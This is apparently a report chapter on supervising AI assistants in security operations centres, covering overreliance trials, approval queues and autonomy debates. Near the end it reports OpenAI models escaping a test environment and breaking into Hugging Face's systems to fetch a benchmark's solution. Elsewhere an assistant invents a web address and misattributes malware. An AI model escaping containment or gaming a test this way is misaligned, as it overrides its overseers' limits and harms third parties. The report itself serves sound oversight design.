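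Some of this agreement was reasonable, because the analysts knew the agent was right 95% of the time when it cleared an email. Of the 20 emails the agent cleared for each analyst, the Aware group judged about 17 correctly and the Control group about 13. The verdicts made analysts more accurate overall but much worse at catching the agent's most dangerous mistake.

#### Wrong "malicious" verdicts

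Bono concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Aware analysts accepted 54% of the false verdicts, but Control analysts called 48% of the same emails malicious without any prompting. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size could have missed an increase of up to about 25 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out rubber-stamping.

These results also provide measured values for the approval formula. Reviewers stopped 46% of the false "malicious" verdicts, close to the assumed half, but they also rejected 12% of the correct ones. In the earlier example of a $20,000 laptop and an assistant that is right nine times in ten, reviewers who performed as they did in the trial would save about $920 per proposal by catching wrong isolations. Their refusals of correct isolations would cost about $10,800 per proposal, if each refusal let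 the attacker do $100,000 of damage. These figures are only a rough guide, because judging an email is a different task from approving an isolation, but they suggest that a SOC should worry about refusals at least as much as about rubber-stamping.

#### How real mistakes might differ

The trial relied on planted errors, which limits what it can show. The agent had actually judged those malicious emails correctly, so they may have been easier than the ones it misses in practice. Analysts might do worse on an email that can fool the agent. On the other hand, the explanation for a real wrong verdict might contain a visible mistake, whereas Bono removed obvious conflicts from the planted errors.

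The analysts were also using the agent for the first time, and 25 emails are too few for a long run of correct verdicts to make anyone less careful. After six months of daily use, they might check less. They might also learn which kinds of email the agent gets wrong.

### Whether to review what the agent clears

Bono infers that analysts gain little by reviewing emails that the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it anyway. The trial's error rates allow a test of this. Suppose that employees report 845 emails, 100 of them malicious, the same share as in the trial's pool. The agent flags 100 emails, of which 80 are malicious, and clears 745, of which 20 are malicious. The totals below are calculated from the trial's rates, and Bono did not report them.

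| Arrangement | Emails analysts read | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews cleared emails | 100 | 70 | About 10 |
| Analysts review them with the verdict shown | 845 | 81 | About 110 |
| Analysts review them with the verdict hidden | 845 | 87 | About 265 |
| Analysts work without an agent | 845 | 79–82 | About 265 |

In every arrangement with an agent, analysts confirm 88% of the 80 attacks the agent flagged, or about 70. They catch 54% of the 20 attacks it did not flag if they see its verdict, or 83% if they judge as well as the Control group did.

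The figure of 87 is the least certain. The Blind group came closest to working with hidden verdicts, but Bono doesn't report its results for each type of email. The Blind group's analysts saw most of the malicious emails first, then twenty emails in random order, only one of them malicious. Some may have become less alert before they reached that one. The Control group saw its emails in random order.

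If nobody reviews the emails the agent clears, the company catches fewer attacks than it would without the agent. Bono found no statistically significant fall in the share of attacks caught, but the trial could easily have missed a fall of 15 percentage points. The real agent's performance in Microsoft's internal measurements was close to the 80% that the planted errors imitated, so it probably misses a meaningful number of attacks.

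Skipping cleared emails would save time, since reviewing 745 of them at one minute each takes about 12 hours. Reviewers also raise false alarms, and they raise many more when verdicts are hidden. The trial's scoring may have inflated the number of false alarms. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so they had a reason to call doubtful emails malicious.

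If each false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up, every additional attack that reviewers catch requires about 2.7 hours of work with the verdict shown and 3.3 hours with it hidden. That work is easy to justify if one successful phishing email can lead to a stolen payroll database, but harder to justify if most of the attacks would have failed anyway. An employee who reports an email has probably not fallen for it, so the main benefit is to protect the other recipients, of whom there were eleven in the payroll case.

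If the agent missed 2 attacks in 100 instead of 20, each additional catch would take about 30 hours. Bono's advice may therefore suit a later version of the agent, but it is hard to justify for one that misses a fifth of attacks.

### Six analysts and 108 tickets

Between late April and July 2026, six analysts in the university SOC used an assistant on 108 tickets during their ordinary work. For each ticket, the assistant drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation, and Banstola and colleagues compared the draft with the report the analyst filed.

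The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of tickets, and in about a third they copied it word for word. They kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Many were therefore willing to use the assistant's evidence without accepting its judgement, which is reassuring.

In the 34 tickets where analysts rejected the assistant's recommendation, they deleted the proposed action and recommended none. They never added an action that the assistant had left out, and they made its verdict more serious in only two tickets. These corrections reduced unnecessary work, but they could hardly have caught a missed attack.

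In 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. The analysts often had good reason, since they knew things about the university that the assistant couldn't look up. But someone who reopened one of those tickets after a later break-in would find a firm conclusion and no sign of the original doubt.

#### What a screenshot can confirm

At first the analysts hardly used the assistant. It reported its lookup results as text, which they refused to rely on even when it was correct. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. In their own reports, analysts always attached screenshots from the services they had consulted.

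The researchers then changed the software so that it captured the web page behind each lookup. Analysts brought the assistant only three tickets in the four weeks before this change and the other 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. By the final weeks, the assistant was handling nearly half of the SOC's tickets. A later improvement to the report layout may also have helped.

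A screenshot is good evidence that a lookup was run and of what it returned, because the model can't invent the image. It doesn't show that the lookup was relevant. In one ticket, the alert's reference notes linked to a known piece of malware as an example. The assistant looked up that malware and reported it as being on the university's machine, although nothing connected the two. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless. A screenshot of that lookup would still have been genuine. A screenshot also can't show that the assistant failed to run a search it should have run.

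#### Why reuse doesn't measure accuracy

Analysts can reuse a report because it is correct or because they missed a mistake. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts weren't independent judges of accuracy. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and may have avoided the ones they expected it to get wrong.

The researchers still take some comfort from the edits analysts made and the mistakes they caught. In one case, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from. However, analysts rarely asked such questions, since they sent the assistant a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

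### Mistakes with no warning sign

Research on other kinds of AI agent helps explain why a wrong dismissal or an incomplete investigation is so easy to accept. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks didn't detect.

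People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while highly confident in their answers. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An investigation report that omits one of the attacker's footholds is like code with a silent defect, because nothing goes wrong until the attacker comes back.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task seemed unimportant, or after the AI had repeatedly done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Bainbridge had described the same change in plant operators.

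Showing reviewers more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When given a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. A SOC that judges a new review screen by its analysts' speed and confidence could therefore wrongly conclude that the screen improves safety.

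Explanations can make overreliance worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with explanations, and much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong. Their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change. This may partly explain the results of the phishing trial, where each false "not malicious" verdict came with a fluent explanation. The trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, because the Aware group always had both.

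### Ten seconds to decide

Reviewers in a SOC often have little time. In the earlier example, requiring approval to isolate a laptop saved money only if the reviewer answered within about 19 seconds. The recent experiments with time limits this short come from outside security, and their results are mixed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

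Wrong AI advice sometimes led experts to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 decisions (about 7%) in each condition. Time pressure did increase the average error of the experts' estimates in these cases, from 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it.

The experts also moved closer to the AI's answer when they were short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

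The 7% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the researchers divided by all decisions, including those where the AI was right. The advice brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it turned 38 correct judgements about the 25% threshold into wrong ones and corrected 29. An assistant can therefore improve a reviewer's average performance and still cause more mistakes than it corrects when the reviewer has to choose between two actions.

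In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 members of the public. Each participant saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated face-recognition system's verdict and could change their answer. Everyone knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

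People changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after 10 seconds. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the share of correct answers by 44% in the 2-second trials and by 31% in the 10-second trials. This difference isn't statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. People's confidence had a clearer effect. Those who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

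With the system's help, people were right 79% of the time, up from 65% without it, but the system alone would have been right 92% of the time. They often overruled it when it was correct and accepted too many of its wrong answers. A SOC can't assume that adding a reviewer makes an assistant more accurate. The reviewer needs information or skill that the assistant lacks, such as knowing that the clerk is on holiday.

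More time doesn't always reduce reliance on an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had longer to decide, which may be an improvement if the recommendations are good. Taken together, the experiments suggest that hurried people rely somewhat more on an AI, but they don't establish how many more of its mistakes those people accept. Results from a countdown for a single image also can't safely be generalized to a queue of 200 alerts near the end of a night shift.

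### Who follows wrong advice

Experience offers reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

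| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still followed many of those suggestions. A real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary practice.

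Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

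The cadets also changed their answers more often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they learned that it was still being tested (4.6%). This information made almost no difference among the public. Military training may have taught the cadets to ask how much trust a system deserves.

Other explanations are possible. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made such AI familiar, and the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than chance. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference.

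They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates people's distrust. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total, so it seems to include many in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

Reviewers may not take more care when a mistake would be more serious. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes tended to defer to wrong AI advice more, though this effect was only a trend. Those who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice, but they also rejected correct advice more often. The study didn't involve security staff, but a SOC still shouldn't assume that an analyst who approves laptop isolations with little scrutiny will be more critical when the proposal concerns the payroll server.

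### Skills that reviewers stop using

Analysts need to know how to do the work to overrule an assistant. If assistants take over routine triage and investigation, analysts will get less practice at both, but it is uncertain whether they will lose much skill as a result.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

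The study has serious weaknesses. It followed only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. It also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence on deskilling "nascent" and defines deskilling as occurring when people who have used AI for a while make worse decisions without it than they would have if they had never used it. Comparing the same people before and after they use AI can't measure this by itself, because something else may have changed in the meantime. Measuring it also requires a similar group that kept working without AI, which the colonoscopy study didn't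 have.

Newcomers may be at more risk than experienced staff because they can fail to learn a skill at all. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper that argues for taking deskilling more seriously, summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the assistant passively. They also didn't finish significantly faster.

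In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. People who find puzzles hard probably ask for more help, so asking may not have caused the difference. The study also found that later performance depended less on how often people asked than on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves.

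The phishing trial suggests that practice may matter in security too. Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their more experienced colleagues, probably, Bono thinks, because junior analysts spend more of their time sorting reported emails. If so, the senior analysts had become worse at a task they no longer did often, and AI was not the cause.

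At the university SOC, most analysts are students who work there for a year or two and learn mainly by handling tickets. Banstola and colleagues gave the assistant only to people with at least six months' experience, so everyone who used it had first learned to triage by hand. One analyst said they spent the time it saved on routine steps examining tickets more deeply, which might build skill. Towards the end of the study, the same analyst said they did not work tickets without the assistant.

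## Arranging human supervision at incident speed

Analysts in the phishing trial corrected only about half of the agent's planted mistakes, even though no attack was under way. A SOC therefore has to choose carefully which decisions to bring to reviewers, and when. It can ask a person to approve each action, authorise a class of actions in advance, watch an assistant that acts alone and stop or reverse its actions, or check a sample of the assistant's work later.

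### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Errors a person can catch | How quickly | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A wrong target or a poorly supported action | Before the action, but only after a wait | The action doesn't run and the attacker carries on |
| Advance authorisation of a class | A kind of action that is too dangerous to automate | Before any incident | The action runs, since nobody needs to answer |
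| Automatic action with a stop or undo | Actions with visible bad effects | Minutes if someone is watching, hours if not | The mistake stands and the assistant may repeat it |
| Later review of a sample | Repeated mistakes, including wrong dismissals | Days to months | Mistakes continue unnoticed |

Only approval lets a person stop a particular mistake before it does harm, but it requires a rule for unanswered requests. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes one such rule. If a customer requires approval before the company's endpoint tool removes malicious files, each request expires after seven days and then counts as a refusal. A malicious file could therefore remain on a machine even after the week is up because nobody reviewed the request. In a 2026 blog post, Everywan said that mid-sized companies should pay particular attention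 to this rule.

Microsoft recommends full automation instead, and reports that customers using it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. Expired requests may explain part of that gap. Microsoft sells the product, though, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless files full automation removed.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance shared by the Five Eyes intelligence partners, recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. This is good advice for deleting records, which can wait, but it works less well for containment, because an attacker keeps going while the assistant waits. If nobody answers a containment request, it should go to a second person within minutes, and the assistant should have a smaller, reversible step it can take in the meantime.

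Authorising actions in advance removes the wait for approval. Petri's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Automated Investigation and response (AIR)* describes an email security product that carries out remediation its customer has approved beforehand, without further approval from the security team. The person who authorises a class of actions can rule out dangerous ones, but can't catch the assistant picking the wrong account during an incident. The authorisation can also go out of date. If the engineering firm authorises isolation of all workstations in January and moves a payroll program onto one of them in March, the authorisation covers a payroll machine that nobody considered when approving it. Each authorisation should have an expiry date and refer to the current inventory.

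If an assistant acts on its own while a person watches, its safety depends on that person's ability to stop it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled people on how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Early results in *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* (2026) show that 56% of respondents did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected to need longer. An assistant that wrongly isolated laptops at the pace in the earlier example, 500 in ten minutes, would cut off 3,000 in an hour, which would cost $60 million at $20,000 per laptop.

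Reviewing a sample of decisions later suits mistakes that nobody reports, such as wrongly dismissed alerts. By contrast, an employee whose laptop loses its connection will usually call the help desk. As calculated earlier, random checks of dismissals can take months or years to turn up a missed attack. A reviewer would probably find a missed attack sooner by concentrating on dismissals that followed failed or empty searches, where the agents in ALERT-BENCH did worst. Some random checks are still necessary, because an assistant may have weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

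#### Who decides what needs approval

The four arrangements work best together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out a framework for AI in software security with five levels of autonomy. At the level called bounded autonomy, a machine acts alone within a pre-authorised range of reversible actions, while a person can halt it at any time and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. The framework also separates the operator, who approves individual actions, from the supervisor, who decides which actions need approval. On a night shift with one analyst, this separation prevents a tired person from widening the assistant's powers to clear a backlog.

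The assistant also shouldn't decide which actions need human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats how an agent can reliably identify actions consequential enough to need approval as an open question. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to leave the choice to the people who design or operate the system. A design for regulated companies, *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), sorts actions into three tiers much as the directorate would want, but has the main agent assign each action to its tier. If that agent misjudges how severe or reversible an action is, the action could go ahead without approval. It is safer to leave this decision to an ordinary program, like those that check response plans against rules.

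### Why approval fails in a surge

Approval gates often work well in a trial, when requests are few, and then fail during a large attack. Suppose that one reviewer needs an average of 5 minutes per request and that requests arrive at random. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average wait before the review begins is

wait = 5 minutes × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. A reviewer can handle at most 12 requests an hour, so u is the number of requests per hour divided by 12.

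| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 1 minute |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | 1.7 minutes |

At 11 requests an hour, the reviewer still has five free minutes an hour, yet requests wait 55 minutes on average. Free minutes during a quiet spell can't be saved for a busy one, and a reviewer with almost no slack takes hours to clear a backlog. The model assumes that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the waits for one reviewer would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply.

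For the payroll server in the earlier example, requiring approval was worthwhile only if the answer came within about 24 minutes. One reviewer could meet that limit for up to roughly ten requests an hour. Many SOCs may already be too slow. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which alerts waited an average of 55 minutes, and a median of 23, before an analyst picked them up. If approval requests waited as long, about half of these organisations would take at least 23 minutes to start reading them, leaving almost none of the 24 minutes for a decision.

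The formula gives long-run averages for a steady flow of requests, but attacks come in bursts. If an assistant finds 40 suspicious machines at 02:07 and asks to isolate each one, a single reviewer will reach the last request at 05:22. By 02:36, when an average attacker would have broken out, the reviewer will have finished five. An attacker who knew about the approval rule could deliberately fill the queue by setting off harmless alerts.

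A reviewer can clear the queue by reading less. If the reviewer spends only one minute on each request, the average wait at 11 requests an hour falls from 55 minutes to 13 seconds. A manager who monitored only waiting times would see a large improvement, although the reviewer might now be approving every request.

A better way to shorten the wait is to add a second reviewer. The table shows a large reduction, so an on-call rota for surges may help more than a faster assistant. The SOC can also put the most important requests first. If two of the 11 requests each hour concern servers and go to the front, they wait about 5.5 minutes on average, while the other nine wait about 66. That longer wait is tolerable only if the assistant can take a temporary step without approval.

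Grouping related actions also helps. Forty isolations based on the same evidence could go to the reviewer as one decision, with any server or director's laptop listed separately so that it isn't approved unnoticed. The most effective measure is to stop requiring human approval for actions that are easy to reverse. In *SENTINEL-RL*, an experimental SOC agent, a second AI agent checks each reversible containment step, and only irreversible changes wait for a person. Based on the timings in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), one complete response took about 6.3 seconds. A five-minute review would make it take nearly fifty times as long, even with no queue.

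### Designing the review

Reviewers who receive fewer requests have time to examine each one properly, but they also need a screen and a routine that help them disagree with the assistant. Little evidence supports any particular design. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, found no study devoted mainly to how people work with such an agent during long-term real use. The university SOC's deployment probably comes closest, but it had only six analysts.

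The best-supported method is to have reviewers judge before they see the assistant's verdict. In the phishing trial, analysts who worked without the agent missed far fewer of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, but they also raised many more false alarms, so this method creates too much extra work to use on every alert. It suits high-stakes decisions and the later review of dismissed alerts, where a reviewer who can see the verdict tends to repeat it.

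Reviewers also need to check evidence at its source. Analysts at the university hardly used their assistant until it supplied screenshots of its lookups. The Australian Signals Directorate asks developers to make agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. A link that reruns the search would be better, because a reviewer could widen the dates or correct the account name.

The screen should also show which data are missing. In a survey of 100 security chiefs, Strike48 (2026), which sells agents for security work, found that 84% could not access all of their log data. An assistant at such a company will often investigate with incomplete logs, and reviewers can't allow for gaps they don't know about. "No suspicious transfers found; network records missing from 01:40 to 02:20" is much more useful to them than "no suspicious transfers found" alone.

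#### Showing confidence according to the cost of error

A screen that reports a 90% chance that an alert is harmless invites the analyst to close it. If missing an attack costs far more than opening a harmless alert, a 10% chance of an attack is a strong reason to investigate. In January 2026, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposed showing confidence next to a threshold based on these costs:

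threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation is 1/11, or about 9%. The analyst would see a calibrated probability of attack, a label for how uncertain the model is, and a recommendation to escalate anything above 9%.

The paper tested this on recorded network traffic with two conventional machine-learning models, logistic regression and a random forest. It compared the 9% threshold with an ordinary display with a 50% escalation threshold and a misleading display on which analysts escalate only at 70%.

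| Model and display | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression, 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest, 9% | 77 | 18,007 |

The experiment did not test how people respond to the display. The "analysts" were rules that escalated every alert above the chosen threshold, so the gains come from lowering that threshold and recalibrating the model. The researchers planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but had not run it, citing limits on resources and ethics approval. Real analysts might ignore a recommendation to investigate an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless, especially after the first fifty such alerts turn out to be harmless.

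One safeguard in the design also had no effect in this test. It was meant to escalate highly uncertain alerts even if they fell below the 9% threshold, but the researchers defined high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every such alert was already above the threshold.

The formula is sound, and a SOC can use it with its own costs. The costs in the earlier triage example give a threshold of about 0.01%, which is so low that a percentage alone would mislead almost anyone. "Twenty times our limit for closing an alert" would be clearer than "99.8% likely harmless", though nobody has tested either wording on analysts.

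#### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

A SOC can test whether reviewers are checking the assistant's proposals by planting wrong ones and blocking them before they take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, along with recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It argues that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be careless or may have an excellent assistant, and planted errors can show which. Getting a precise estimate takes time, since a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

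Staff also need to practise without the assistant, so that they can still overrule it or take over when it fails. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from Bainbridge's work on industrial operators and the uncertain studies of deskilling in medicine and programming. In a survey of 500 security professionals that the research firm Omdia ran for Rapid7 (2026), 41% were actively worried about over-reliance on AI. Rapid7 sells monitoring by human analysts as well as AI, so it has reason to publicise that worry.

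A team could rework one old incident a month by hand and compare its findings with the original report. In the same session, it could time how long it takes to switch the assistant off, which most of ISACA's respondents could not say.

### What security leaders say they allow

Companies that sell security AI ran most of the 2026 surveys on this subject, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their SOC, 70% let it act with approval, and 13% let it only recommend. Kohgadai's survey for Prophet Security found more independent action. In that survey, 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically and another 13% extended this to medium-risk actions, but no respondents gave it full autonomy.

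Much of the gap between 14% and 43% may come from wording. Darktrace asked for one level for the whole SOC, so a company that isolates laptops automatically but requires approval for servers could reasonably have chosen "with approval". Prophet's categories would have counted that company's automatic actions.

Darktrace also found that 18% of security chiefs, but only 9% of threat analysts, believed their AI could act independently. Darktrace thinks executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. If so, some executives are wrong about who is supervising what. The gap may also exist because the two groups work at different companies.

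Security leaders accept much more AI autonomy in principle than they have put into practice. In *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), a survey of more than 450 security leaders by Torq, which sells SOC automation, 72% were comfortable with full autonomy for incidents of medium severity and below. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) reports that only 3% wanted human approval for everything, and that 92% were confident in AI for containment but just 37% used it for that. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% of security chiefs agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, but 22% were ready to automate it fully. Sellers present such gaps as hesitation that a better product would overcome.

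Some of the hesitation comes from experience. In the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 professionals, 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, OODA Loop reports. In Kohgadai's survey, 22% of teams using AI said its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's only 50–69% of the time, and 57% still required a person to review every verdict before closing an alert.

Respondents often name transparency as the remedy. Darktrace found that 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, and 46% of Torq's respondents said that full transparency would raise their confidence. Greater confidence isn't necessarily an improvement, because in the experiments described in the previous section, explanations made people rely more on an AI even when it was wrong. A SOC should extend an assistant's authority because its measured error rate is low, whether or not its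 explanations are convincing.

### The dispute over acting alone

The case for removing human approval rests on speed. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports on a security conference in March where Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, called human approval "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said that her profession already relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, said that PayPal recognises some attack patterns with enough certainty that it responds without a person. Google Cloud sells AI models and security tools. PayPal and Vodafone speak mainly as users of these tools, although Vodafone also sells security services to businesses.

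DeSousa said that breakout times had fallen to under 30 seconds, but that matches CrowdStrike's fastest case rather than its average. Most AI agents would also be too slow to stop attacks that fast, so such attacks justify fixed rules like PayPal's more than an agent with broad authority. Speed is a much stronger reason to give an agent that authority when intrusions take five to thirty minutes, which is long enough for the agent to finish but too short to get through a queue of approvals.

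Others want people to keep making the important decisions. Jon Oltsik, an industry analyst, told SiliconANGLE at the Black Hat conference that humans are still needed to make decisions "and will be". SiliconANGLE discloses that its video arm is a paid media partner of the event. ISACA describes an emerging model in which agents stop and get a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation. Such signatures would leave a record for auditors, whom ISACA represents. In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for human approval of high-impact actions. The directorate has no product to sell, but it doesn't suffer the harm when a company responds too slowly.

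Human approval is most valuable when an action can't be undone, because noticing a mistake quickly won't restore a deleted backup. But the surge calculation applies to high-risk actions too, so a SOC that keeps approval for them needs enough people available to answer requests.

A third group would build the limits into the assistant's permissions. In *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, Gibson (2026) reports the view of Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at Dariel, a software company with an interest in clients adopting AI. Slankamenac would give the assistant less authority as actions become harder to reverse or affect more systems, and would prohibit some actions entirely. Business leaders would decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, accepting that perhaps 1–2% of actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

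That tolerance may be too generous or too strict, depending on the action. An assistant that took 40 actions a day with a 2% error rate would make about 290 mistakes a year. These would cost about $58,000 a year if each one wrongly disabled a clerk's account overnight, at $200 for a help desk call, but $5.8 million if each one isolated a laptop, at $20,000 per mistake. Slankamenac's figure is far better than the roughly 30% of containment actions that the models in OpenSec got wrong, so a SOC can't assume its assistant will achieve it.

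Permissions also depend on software that a capable model might break. The Australian Signals Directorate's July statement followed a test in which OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were attempting a hacking benchmark. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and onto the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour, so a SOC's assistant is much less likely to do this. The incident is still a reason to monitor an assistant from a separate system and to keep the off switch where the assistant can't reach it.

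The three groups disagree less than their slogans suggest. Khalfan removes people only from a narrow class of responses, and Slankamenac wants approval for decisions with serious consequences. The groups still disagree about urgent, disruptive actions when nobody is available to approve them, such as disconnecting the payroll server at 2 a.m.

### The stolen account at 2 a.m.

The engineering firm's managers can settle most of this before the attack by authorising the assistant to end sessions and disable ordinary staff accounts if two independent records point to a takeover. At 02:07, the sign-in log shows the new country and the file server shows the unusual copying, so the assistant disables the clerk's account and pages the night analyst. If the clerk turns out to be working on holiday, the analyst restores the account.

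The file server needs a different rule. Disabling the account and ending its sessions should stop the copying, so the assistant asks to disconnect the server only if it finds signs that the attacker controls the machine itself. It sends the request to the duty manager, with the evidence before the recommendation, a list of any missing logs, and a warning that the payroll run starts at 6 a.m. After ten minutes without an answer, the system calls the manager's deputy. After twenty minutes, the assistant blocks the server's traffic to outside addresses but leaves it connected to the firm's own network, and someone has until the payroll run to lift the block. A skilled attacker might still damage files on the server, but the firm accepts that risk rather than let an assistant stop everyone's pay by itself.

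The day shift must also be able to take over. The review of network agents suggests judging a handover by whether the next team can recover the current theory, the remaining doubts, the actions taken, who is responsible for what, and the next safe step. For this incident, the handover note would have to mention that the second phone is still registered.

| Action | Required authority | If nobody answers |
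|---|---|---|
| Search logs and gather evidence | None; a reviewer checks a sample later | The search continues |
| Dismiss an alert about the payroll server | Night analyst, who judges before seeing the assistant's verdict | The alert stays open and the system pages a second analyst |
| End the clerk's sessions and disable the account | Authorised in advance if two independent records agree | The account stays disabled |
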